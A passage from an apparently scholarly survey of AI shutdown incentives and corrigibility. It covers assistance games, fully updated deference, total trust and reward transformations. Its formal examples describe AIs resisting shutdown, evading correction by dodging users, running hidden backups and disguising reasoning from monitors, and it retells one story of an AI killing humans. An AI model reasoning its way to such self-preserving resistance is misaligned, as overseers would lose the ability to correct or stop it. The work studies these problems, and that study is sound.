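Thornley accepts that such agents can be reckless. One that cares only about its user's bank balance would steal $2 instead of earning $1, even if the theft was almost certain to get it shut down before it could make another $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is reasonable for mistakes people can undo, but it doesn't help if a trial does lasting harm.

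A learning agent may also interfere before it knows the result of its trial. Suppose a life of one round and a life of four are equally likely, whatever the trial shows. The agent can build a device that, only if the activity turns out to be good, raises the chance of the long life to 90 per cent. Long lives would then contain a good activity more often, which would raise the sum of expected utilities over the two lengths from 0.1 to about 0.34. The agent would therefore give up as much as about 0.12 in utility for the device.

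Thornley calls this behaviour "managing the news". The agent has to bind itself in advance, because it would no longer gain by resisting once it had seen the result. Thornley expects this to be rare in practice, partly because building devices that bind the agent uses up resources. That seems less reassuring for an agent whose main purpose is to run trials.

### Training agents to be neutral about length

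*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to train these preferences. Agents collected coins on small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Each agent faced the same grid repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices. The researchers multiplied its reward in the i-th run by λ^(a − (i − 1)/k). Here λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length of life, and k is the number of lengths available. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that chose the long life in the first two runs gets 90 per cent of the usual reward in the third if it chooses the long life again, and about 111 per cent if it switches. Because it can't remember which length it has chosen more often, it does best to choose at random.

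On grids they had not seen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 for neutrality, a measure of how randomly they chose between lengths. They also collected about three quarters of the coins available in the time they chose, 11 and 18 per cent more than agents with ordinary rewards. A language model trained on written versions of the task scored 0.96 for neutrality and collected everything available. These results are good evidence that the training carries over to new grids, but they do not test the conflict between learning and shutdown, because the agents could see every coin and its value from the start.

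Thorstad objects that agents indifferent to how long they run pass up large benefits. On one grid, pressing a button extends the agent's life from two steps to five and lets it collect more coins. An indifferent agent presses it only about half the time, no matter how many more coins a longer life would bring. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax". People can avoid some of the loss by extending a useful agent's run themselves, but only if they know the extra time is worthwhile, and an agent in the middle of a trial may know this before they do.

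### Patience in the prediction but not in the goal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticizes Thornley's proposal for causing a similar loss of performance. Hudson also objects that the agent may act as if a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command were a certainty.

Hudson's alternative first lets the agent freely refuse any shutdown or change of goal, so it has no reason to try to prevent the request. It then changes the reward so that the agent receives all of it as soon as it chooses an action. That reward is what the action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused all changes, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The agent's new discount factor is zero, so it gives later rewards no weight.

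In the two-state example, with p = 0.3 and an original γ of 0.9, running a trial now is worth 2.3 if nobody can stop the agent, and waiting a round first is worth 2.07. The transformed agent gets 2.3 + δ for running the trial and accepting shutdown, 2.3 for running it and refusing, and 2.07 + δ for waiting and accepting. It runs the trial and shuts down if told to. The value of later learning affects which activity the agent chooses but gives it no reason to resist shutdown.

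Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce performance before a request arrives. The proof assumes that agents with different goals get the same results from the same actions, and that each action's value is predicted accurately. In experiments, the method worked on small grids. A version written into language models' prompts sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

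The method works only if every way of blocking a request leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, because any way that didn't would be as attractive as leaving the channel alone. The transformed agent also ignores how soon it will stop. If the clinic's manager has already decided to switch the agent off after one round, the trial is worth −0.4, but the agent still gets 2.3 + δ for starting it.

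## Repeated decisions and the argument from future updating

An agent can stay on to learn from people as well as from the results of its own work. The off-switch game does not model this because it ends after one answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer sequences of decisions to future work, and Benavoli and colleagues planned to study a repeated version of their signalling game next.

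Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave study the many-round case in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a class of games that includes the off-switch game. Researchers now usually call them assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard form, in which the human's behaviour is the robot's ultimate source of information about their shared utility function.

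### A hundred rounds and two proposals

In Freedman and Gleave's version, the robot can do one of four things in each round: take one of two actions, a or b, propose one of them to the human, do nothing, or switch itself off for good. The human responds to a proposal by approving it or telling the robot to shut off, and the robot then decides what to do. Because the human cannot force the robot off, the game covers whether the robot obeys the human's response as well as whether it asks for one. Payoffs add up across rounds without discounting.

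Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and in each round action a is worth −1 and action b is worth +1. The robot proposes a, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. If this were the only round, and the robot knew nothing about b, it would do best to obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the first round, and propose b in the second. The human approves, and the robot can collect 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, whereas obeying would have given it 0.

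The robot needs very little confidence in b to prefer staying on. If it assigns probability p to b being worth +1 and expects a veto otherwise, staying on is worth 99p, which is positive for any p above zero. Even a 1 per cent chance that b is good makes staying on worth 0.99. In the two-state example, a pessimistic agent accepted shutdown because the first round of a trial could do harm, but here the robot can ask without risk. Freedman and Gleave conclude that a robot with other actions left to propose will generally not shut off when told to.

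The disobedience is mild, however. The robot drops a as soon as the human objects and does nothing until it has made another proposal. Freedman and Gleave find that the disobedient agents in their models typically pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and looking for a range of behaviour that is safe enough even if it doesn't meet the strict definition.

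### A third answer

With only two answers, the human has to give the same reply whether she dislikes a or wants the robot to stop altogether. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot not to carry out the proposal but lets it stay on. A human who knows that b is worth 1 will answer "wait" when the robot proposes a. If she says "off" instead, the robot can infer that b is not worth doing either. Its p then falls to zero, which lowers the value of staying on, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

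This repair relies on the human never saying "off" by mistake. Suppose the robot initially thinks b is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a human who should say "wait" says "off" one time in ten. If we ignore mistakes about a, the probability that b is good after an "off" is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1 in 11. Staying on to ask about b could gain up to 99 good rounds, so it is worth up to 9. With ten rounds left, it would be worth at most about 0.9.

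Freedman and Gleave expect human errors to grow with the length of the game, because the human may have to judge a many-round plan that branches at each of her answers. A robot that knows this becomes more willing to disregard her. They propose asking people only about small, single actions, which are easier to judge. One objection, raised in a comment published with their post, is that this may not be safe. If an AI asked someone to approve the individual bits it was sending over an internet connection, that person would have little idea what the bits would do.

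### When every question has a price

Asking about every small action also takes a lot of the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but would be practically useless. If the robot has to account for the time feedback takes, its best plan is to sometimes act without asking.

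Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that an action is worth +1, and otherwise the action is worth −1. A correct answer from the human is worth 0.05 to the robot, so it asks only if asking loses it less than that. If the same action will come up 100 times, and the robot has no other way to find out whether it is good, a single answer is worth 5. When asking loses it some value, the robot will therefore ask about actions it will repeat many times and use its own judgement on most actions it takes only once.

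The cost of a question also lowers the value of staying on to ask it. In the 100-round game, a robot that gives b a 1 per cent chance of being good prefers to shut off if a question costs more than 0.99. The cost therefore makes the robot less likely to consult people before it acts and more likely to stop when they tell it to. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call such a robot corrigible, because it sometimes acts before anyone can object but still values feedback and shuts off when explicitly told to.

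### The problem of fully updated deference

Freedman and Gleave's robot stays on because the human has more to tell it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a more general argument, in which an AI stays on until it has learned what it needs from people and then no longer needs their decisions. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this argument as an objection to a plan for designers who cannot write down what they value. They would give an AI several candidate utility functions and make it uncertain which one is right. They would then tell it that they know something about its true goal that it doesn't, so it should let them switch it off.

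The article's example has three candidates, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with probability one third. It assumes they conflict, so no single outcome is close to best for all of them. It also assumes that humans know which candidate is right and would achieve a fairly good outcome by its standard if the AI left things to them.

The AI has begun to favour U₁ when it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It takes this as proof that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with even odds. It could carry on with U₁ regardless, pursue one of the other two, look for the compromise that does best on average, or shut down. Shutting down beats the compromise when

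0.5 × U₂(c) + 0.5 × U₃(c) < 0.5 × U₂(h₂) + 0.5 × U₃(h₃).

Here c is the compromise outcome, and h₂ and h₃ are the outcomes that humans would bring about if U₂ or U₃, respectively, were correct. On the left, one outcome has to satisfy both functions, while on the right, humans produce an outcome suited to whichever function is correct. Humans can therefore be much less capable than the AI and still do better than its compromise.

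Suppose the most the AI could achieve, as measured by the right function, is 100. Pursuing the wrong function scores 0, the compromise scores 50 by either function, and humans working alone would score 60, or more if they went on to build a corrected successor.

| The AI's policy | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
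| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the last row, the AI would shut down, but that result depends on the candidates. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score higher than anything humans would do. A long list of conflicting candidates favours the humans. With 20 equally likely candidates that compete for the same resources, a compromise scores only 5 by each, so the humans need to score just over 5.

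The policy in the last row makes the plan fail. An AI that expects to find out which function is right can aim as accurately as the humans, and with greater ability. It doesn't have to become certain, because if it ends up choosing the right function with probability r, the policy is worth 100r, which beats shutdown when r is above 0.6. If the humans' 60 would come at once, an AI with γ = 0.9 could spend four rounds learning and still prefer to stay on, and one with γ = 0.99 could spend fifty.

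Adding candidates makes the problem worse in this respect. With two candidates, full learning raises the AI's expected score from 50 to 100, and with 20, it raises the score from 5 to 100. Greater doubt gives the AI a stronger reason to prefer shutdown to acting on a guess, but it also increases what the AI gains by staying on to remove the doubt.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument as a story. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. The humans try to switch it off, pointing out that if it lets them take over, they will fill the universe with things they love, many of them in their favourite colour. The AI asks what the colour is, and they tell it red. It needs their knowledge only once, so it then kills them all and makes red paperclips.

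The AI in the story learns before it strikes, but an AI that only expects to learn already has a reason to protect itself. If people can predict that it will want to act without interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too. Arbital concludes that such an AI would behave like one with a fixed goal, T, which is whatever its uncertain goal will become after all the updating. If T is what humans value, nobody needs to shut the AI down, but if it isn't, the uncertainty has not made the AI any easier to correct. The AI would also resist attempts to rewrite its list of candidate goals, for the same reason that an AI with a fixed goal would resist a new one.

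### Making the right answer impossible to learn

The AI stays on only because it expects to learn. Designers might therefore try to make it believe that no observation could show which candidate function is right. Yudkowsky thinks this would also remove its reason to shut down. The AI accepts shutdown because it believes humans would do one thing if U₂ is right and another if U₃ is, which implies that it can find out which is right by watching them.

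Suppose instead that humans would behave exactly the same way in both cases, and would still score 60 by the right function. Then a single outcome scores 60 by both U₂ and U₃. An AI at least as capable as the humans could bring about that outcome itself, or a better one, so it has no need to shut down.

Designers could also make the AI uncertain about its goal in a way that is unrelated to human behaviour and that no evidence could resolve. The humans would then know nothing useful to it, so it would have no reason to defer to them. Like any agent that can learn no more about its goal, it would act on the average of the goals it still considers possible.

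This reasoning has a small gap, because humans might know the right function but do nothing that reveals it until the AI is off. An AI that believed this could not learn by staying on, and would prefer the humans' 60 to a compromise worth 50. It would have to believe that nothing people had said or done had revealed the function, which is hard to reconcile with their knowing it. It would also have to believe that it could not pretend to be off and watch. The Arbital article notes that an AI might run a hidden backup while people shut down the original hardware.

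The article considers another approach, which Yudkowsky offers only as a direction for research. Ideally, an AI that saw people trying to shut it down would infer that acting on even its fully updated beliefs would serve its true goal worse than humans would if left to themselves. But an agent that learns of an error in its beliefs normally corrects the error and then trusts the corrected beliefs. Yudkowsky compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. You must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever city you end up choosing. Taking the warning into account does not help you choose. An AI would need to believe a similar warning about its own reasoning, with shutdown as the only choice exempt from it.

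### Is the fault in the prior?

Stuart Russell replied to the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell says the AI in the paperclip story could be certain of its terrible goal only if its designers had given it a prior, meaning its beliefs before any evidence, in which humans want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has probability zero. Russell's proposed AI would start with a weak prior over many possibilities and narrow it down gradually. In the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

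Ivan Vendrov makes a similar case. There are again three candidates, but one of them is what humans truly value. The AI refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than the humans by the standard of whichever candidate is right. If it is correct, shutting it down would be bad by the humans' own values. If it is mistaken, a more capable AI should be less likely to make the same mistake. Vendrov therefore attributes the problem in Yudkowsky's example to its prior, which assigned zero probability to the humans' true values. Vendrov adds that training may favour AI systems that act effectively over those with accurate beliefs, so a powerful system could still be wrong about whether to stay on.

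An AI can learn people's true values from a small prior probability if the evidence is good. Suppose it gives those values a probability of 1 per cent, and each thing it sees people do is four times as likely under them as under any other candidate. The probability rises to 72 per cent after four observations and to 99.8 per cent after eight. A prior of zero would never rise. Evidence also can't distinguish the true values from a wrong candidate that predicts exactly the same behaviour, because the odds between the two never change.

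Yudkowsky replies to Russell that an AI stops exploring when further evidence no longer seems worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. The doctor in the bandit problem similarly gives up on the new treatment while it might still be the better one. The AI then pursues the average of the candidates it still believes in. Yudkowsky expects that, with any learning rule anyone can currently write down, this average would be far from what humans value.

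Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the policy of staying on and observing. He sees no problem with this if observing is certain to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, he says the AI should announce its plan and let people decide. This works when a refusal is evidence that staying on would be bad by the AI's own goal. Freedman and Gleave's third answer needs the same condition, which holds in their game because the human and the robot share a utility function. In Yudkowsky's example, people may refuse because every candidate on the AI's list is wrong. The AI gives that possibility no weight, so it has to explain the refusal in some other way.

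They also disagree about small errors. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI would still resist shutdown if its final goal were only 0.1 per cent different from human values. Russell replies that people who got at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Both statements can be true. In the numerical example, humans working alone score 60. The AI's refusal to shut down gains them 39.9 if its final goal leads to an outcome worth 99.9 by human values, but loses them 60 if the outcome is worth nothing. In either case the AI expects 100 by its own goal and refuses, so people cannot tell from its refusal which kind of AI they have built.

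For that reason, Vendrov's reply seems correct about the source of the problem, but it offers a designer limited reassurance because people most need a working off switch when they are unsure whether they chose a good prior.

### Value learning and the wish to be corrected

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws a similar lesson. Uncertainty about utility does not by itself keep an AI correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so designers still need a method of learning values that eventually reaches the right answer. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they hoped to do without such a method. Christiano takes Yudkowsky's argument to show that uncertainty does not let them. There is still room for optimism if the AI will not have learned everything for a long time. Christiano understands Russell to hope that the study of human thinking will keep pace with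 AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough.

Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes the usual approach to learning values, in which an AI observes what people say and do, infers what they want, and acts on it, perhaps asking questions along the way. Researchers can start testing this now, which the post describes as a major advantage. The inference is difficult because behaviour is an unreliable guide to preference. For example, the Astral Codex Ten article went through several rewrites, and it raises the question of whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. Somebody has to give the AI rules for interpreting such evidence.

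Russell considers this real progress, and compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But an AI built with a rule that had one mistake would not let people fix it, and if the rule were perfect, nobody would need to switch the AI off.

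An AI that learns values does not automatically want feedback. In *IRL and VOI*, a post on Arbital, Christiano describes a robot that has to deliver a parcel and is 60 per cent sure that the user wants it at home and 40 per cent sure that it should go to the office. A correct delivery scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The robot adopts the more likely goal, home delivery, and pursues it. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch and could correct the robot. There is a 40 per cent chance of a correction, which would count as a failed delivery under the robot's present goal. The robot would therefore take a detour to avoid being seen, even if the detour lowered its score by up to 0.4. If its goal were instead to deliver the parcel to the right place, it would accept the same loss to meet the user.

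Christiano gives two ways to repair the first robot. One is to give it a fixed goal, defined as whatever the evidence will eventually favour, including evidence it has yet to see. The robot then values information about its goal just as it values information about traffic, so it seeks feedback. But like the agent in Yudkowsky's argument, it also has a reason to stay on until it has learned enough.

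The other fix is to have the robot learn what people think of its methods. The user would obviously say no if asked whether the robot should dodge them to escape correction, and the robot can learn to follow that answer as an instruction. The same could apply to dodging a shutdown command. The robot would then comply because people want it to, regardless of what it expected to learn by staying on. Christiano reports becoming much more optimistic about controlling AI after taking this approach seriously.

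Its success depends on whether such a preference would last. Clark finds it plausible that training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown would make corrigibility stable. Christiano has argued that an only roughly corrigible agent would want to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, and researchers often picture this as a basin that nearly corrigible agents roll into. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post from December 2025, disputes this picture. It traces the idea's appeal to the engineering practice of testing a system, understanding its faults and fixing them, a process that a non-corrigible agent generally has incentives to disrupt.

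One reader of that post objected that an agent that updates on evidence always remains correctable, because enough contrary evidence will change its mind however confident it is. The reader added that if the agent met evidence a billion times more likely if it was wrong than if it was right, it ought to start looking for possibilities it had left out. The objection is fair for any possibility the agent takes seriously from the start. But how much a protest changes the agent's mind depends on how the agent explains it. If the agent thinks people protest against good plans one time in a hundred, a single protest can shift the odds by a factor of at most 100, and repeated protests from the same people may add little. Coming up with new possibilities also takes more than conditionalization, which only redistributes probability among the possibilities the agent already considers.

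Other recent proposals supplement uncertainty or don't use it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, as its title indicates, combines uncertainty with gaps in the AI's preferences and with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for losing another.

Hudson objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a human's utility function, and that nobody yet knows how to build such an AI. Hudson's transformed reward can start from any goal, so it would remove the AI's reason to refuse shutdown even if every candidate on the AI's list were wrong.

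## When the command itself is reason enough to stop

So far, the shutdown command in the two-state example has carried no information. But people often tell a system to stop because it is doing harm. If the command is strong enough evidence that the activity is bad by the agent's own goal, the agent prefers to stop, even though it will then learn nothing more.

### How reliable the human has to be

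Suppose the human orders shutdown with probability a if the activity is good and with probability b if it is bad. The order then multiplies the agent's odds that the activity is good by a / b. The agent prefers a trial to shutdown only if those odds are above (1 − γ)L / G, so it does best to comply if

a / b < (1 − γ) × (L / G) × (1 − p) / p,

where p is the probability it gave to the activity being good before the order came.

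Let G and L be equal, and suppose the human never fails to stop a bad activity, so that b = 1. The agent then complies as long as the human's rate of stopping good activities is below these limits:

| Probability that the activity is good, before the order | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no limit | 23% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |

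An agent that is 90 per cent confident and cares only about the next round will obey a human who wrongly stops up to one in nine good activities. At γ = 0.99, it will obey her only if she wrongly stops fewer than one in 900. Theorem 2 of the off-switch game also compares the robot's confidence with the human's accuracy, but that game doesn't include the future. Here, an agent that wrongly obeys loses every later round of a good activity, while one that wrongly continues suffers the loss from only one bad round. The limits on wrongful stops rise in proportion to L, so if a bad round lost ten times as much as a good round gained, a limit of 1.1 per cent would become 11 per cent. If the human caught only half of all bad activities, every limit would halve.

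The rate a includes every order to stop a good activity, whether or not the order is a mistake. Suppose the clinic's manager always stops a harmful style of message, and also stops a helpful one 5 per cent of the time to save money. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, an assistant that hears "stop" without a reason lowers its probability that the style helps from 90 to 31 per cent. A trial is still worth 2.4 to it, so it prefers to continue. The manager could use separate commands for harm and for savings. The assistant would comply with the harm command, because it would be strong evidence that the messages do harm. But the savings command would be no evidence of whether the messages help, so an assistant that didn't care about the clinic's budget would have no reason to obey it.

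If a second manager with the same error rates independently says "stop" too, the probability falls to about 2 per cent and the assistant complies. If she is only passing on the first manager's decision, her order doesn't change the probability.

This reason to comply disappears once the agent knows the answer. After a successful trial, p is 1 and the limit on a is zero, so an agent that complies only because a command is evidence will ignore every later command, however reliable the human is.

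### Listening and deferring

Neth makes a related point about deferring, using Rob, the assistant that books hotels. When the hotel's worth to Alice could be anything from −10 to 90, booking without asking was worth 40 and asking a reliable Alice 40.5. Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking and abiding by the answer is then worth

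0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. The formula for complying gives the same threshold at γ = 0, with G = 45 and L = 5. If Alice needed a hotel every month, and Rob could tell from the first stay whether she liked this one, a monthly γ of 0.9 would lower the threshold to about 0.12 per cent.

Rob might mishear Alice over a bad line. She might also be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically, and these problems are harder to fix. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds a case in which nobody has made a mistake. Someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will interpret this as irrationality and have less reason to defer to her.

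Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem, so he can't expect to lose by listening to Alice before he decides. At an error rate of 2 per cent, listening is worth 40 to him, while deferring is worth about 39.7. If Alice says no, Rob still thinks there is a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. He would book it anyway, because he expects the gain from a good stay to be much larger than the loss from a bad one. Deferring is worth less because it rules out booking after a no. Good's theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to hear people's answers but not to be bound by them.

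If people's answers may mislead Rob, whether they can switch him off depends on his prior over what they value. Neth accepts that Rob's refusal to defer looks reasonable if that prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers find it so hard to write down what people value, and choosing a good prior over those values is presumably just as hard. Neth imagines Rob with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is confident that the plan is right and has some doubt about whether people's answers would reveal what they want, so he goes ahead without asking.

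Designers might try to make Rob certain that people never mislead him. Neth answers that this would give Rob a poor model of human psychology, and so make him bad at many useful tasks. Neth also rejects the claim that failures to defer would be too rare to matter, because misleading signals are common and a single failure could do permanent damage. The example supports the first of these points better than it supports a general prediction. Rob's threshold is so low because he is already 90 per cent sure and has little to lose. With his original range of −40 to 60, the threshold was 31 per cent.

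### Trusting the overseer's judgement

When should an agent prefer someone else's decision to its own? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, give an exact condition, which they call total trust. The agent does not know the expert's probabilities, but it has beliefs about what they might be. It totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

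So if the agent learns that the expert's estimate is high, its own estimate becomes high too. The condition also implies that if the agent learns that the expert's estimate is at most t, its own estimate will be at most t.

The paper proves that, for a finite set of possibilities, an agent totally trusts an expert exactly when it considers letting the expert's probabilities determine its choice at least as good as using its own current probabilities, for every decision. The agent's own utilities apply in both cases. Total trust is also equivalent to the agent expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own by every reasonable measure of accuracy.

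For one half of the proof about decisions, suppose total trust fails for some X and t, meaning the agent expects X to be worth less than t in the cases where the expert's estimate is at least t. Now suppose the choice is between X and a sure payoff very slightly below t. The expert would choose X in exactly those cases, where the agent thinks the sure payoff is better. The agent would therefore rather take the sure payoff than let the expert choose.

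An older principle, Reflection, requires the agent to adopt the expert's probabilities as soon as it learns them. This fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose an agent thinks an activity is equally likely to be good or bad. If the activity is good, the expert is 90 per cent sure that it is good, and if it is bad, the expert is 80 per cent sure that it is bad. When the agent learns that the expert is 90 per cent sure the activity is good, it becomes certain that the activity is good, rather than 90 per cent sure. But it would still let the expert make any decision that depended on whether the activity is good, because in both cases the expert's probability is closer to the truth than the agent's original 50 per cent.

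To apply total trust to shutdown, let X be the value of continuing, as measured by the agent's own goal and including the value of what it would learn. Suppose the overseer orders shutdown exactly when her estimate of X is zero or less. Once she gives the order, an agent that totally trusts her about X will also estimate it at zero or less, so it expects to gain nothing by disobeying.

This requires a lot of the agent's beliefs about her. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that its activity is good, with G = L = 1 and γ = 0.9. The overseer's probability is always either 5 or 95 per cent, and she orders shutdown when it is 5. If the activity is bad, her probability is 5 per cent nine times out of ten. The agent also has to consider how often she is that pessimistic about a good activity:

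| Chance that the overseer is at 5% when the activity is good | Agent's probability after the order | Value of continuing | Does the agent totally trust her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.8 | no |
| 0.4% | 4% | −0.6 | yes |

In the first row, the agent thinks the overseer is right to be worried but too pessimistic, so it continues. In the second, it becomes even more pessimistic than she is.

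The agent also can't totally trust an overseer if it is certain that she is less optimistic than it is. If it knows that her probability that the activity is good is never above 80 per cent, total trust would require its own probability to be no higher than that, but it is 90 per cent sure.

For a stop order to be reason enough to stop, the overseer has to apply the agent's standard for stopping, even if the agent totally trusts her beliefs. At γ = 0.9, a trial is worth running if the activity has more than a 9 per cent chance of being good. A manager who puts patients first might order a stop whenever she thinks the new messages are more likely to do harm than good. An assistant that totally trusts her beliefs can conclude from that order only that the chance of a benefit is at most 50 per cent. If its own probability falls to 30 per cent, a trial is still worth 2.3 to it, so it has a reason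 to disobey her.

Most deference is limited to particular questions. People trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas, and an agent could likewise trust its overseer only about whether its activity does good. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that total trust on a single question is equivalent to preferring that the expert make the decisions that depend on that question. They have shown that this preference implies total trust, but whether total trust implies the preference remains open.

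### Obedience falls as the robot learns

An agent that trusts its overseer at first may lose that trust as it learns more. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and chooses whether to follow it. The human and the robot want the same thing, but only the human knows how much weight each feature of an outcome deserves, so the robot infers these weights from her orders. A "blindly obedient" robot follows every order.

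The human makes fewer mistakes when the actions differ more in value. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β measures how erratic she is. At β = 2, she picks the better of two actions 62 per cent of the time if their values differ by 1, and 92 per cent of the time if they differ by 5.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on its average estimate of the weights given all the orders so far, and that it never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. This best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is, every order is best under all the weights the robot still considers possible, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognize her bad orders, so in the long run it follows only the right ones.

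In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's obedience also fell over time, while its advantage over a blindly obedient robot grew. A more erratic human left more room for improvement in the long run, but the robot learned from her more slowly.

In this model, the robot keeps learning even when it obeys, because the next order comes whatever it does. Wanting to stay on therefore plays no part in its declining obedience. A robot facing a shutdown command may disobey both because it thinks it now knows better than the human and because it wants to go on learning.

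However, the rule for the human's mistakes can reverse the effect of patience. The table of error limits assumed that the human errs equally often whatever is at stake. Suppose instead that she follows Milli and colleagues' rule with β = 2, knows whether the activity is good, and compares the full long-run value of continuing with the zero value of being off. With G = L = 1, these are the results for an agent that starts at p = 0.9:

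| γ | Value of continuing a good activity | a / b | Highest a / b at which the agent complies | Does the agent comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.11 | no |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0108 | 0.0111 | yes, narrowly |
| 0.99 | 100 | almost 0 | 0.0011 | yes |

The patient agent complies because it assumes the human would almost never stop something so valuable by mistake. But if she judges the activity by next week's results, she will stop good activities much more often than the agent expects.

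The robot may also be wrong about what people care about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that left out features that mattered to the human obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot that included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually reached the greatest possible advantage. If the clinic's assistant took no account of patients' annoyance, for example, it could see the manager's order only as a mistake, since attendance was going up. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

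They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it finds the weights that make that order most likely and checks whether it would have chosen the same action using those weights. If the robot has the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot probably has the wrong model, and it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulation, the test removed much of the harm from missing features without making a robot with the right features perform worse.

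### A robot with the wrong goal

With some errors, nothing a robot can learn from a command would make it stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can happen in a series of small games. In the first, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her. Only she knows which of the two it is. The robot has the correct payoffs 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

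The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it thinks both possible payoffs are better than 1. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and the action is worth −50. These games lower the human's average payoff by 2.5. She can win at most 2 in any game, so she loses on average however she plays.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the robot has started the risky action but before it does any harm. The faulty robot ignores the order because it would continue under both of the possibilities it considers, even though it can learn from the order which is more likely. This robot corresponds to an agent in the two-state example that assigns zero probability to its activity being bad. The error has the same effect as leaving the right goal off the list of candidates in the argument about fully updated deference.

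Programming the robot to stop whenever the human says so solves this version of the problem. The human orders the safe action first, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky action anyway. She gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The problem returns if the robot can reach the same outcome by a route on which nobody can stop it. A faulty robot takes that route because it thinks the human might otherwise stop it by mistake, even if she errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Carey tries two ways of changing its rewards:

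| Change to the robot's rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a reward of 100 for shutting down | Faulty robots shut down, but so do correct ones, and the human gets 0 |
| Pay the robot on shutdown what it would have expected from continuing, when avoiding the switch loses it 0.01 | The faulty robot lets the human stop it, and she gets 0.9 on average |
| The same payment, when avoiding the switch gains it 0.01 | The faulty robot avoids the switch, and the human loses on average |

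The robot might gain the last 0.01 by using the switch's parts for something else. The second change therefore depends on a detail that designers may not be able to control.

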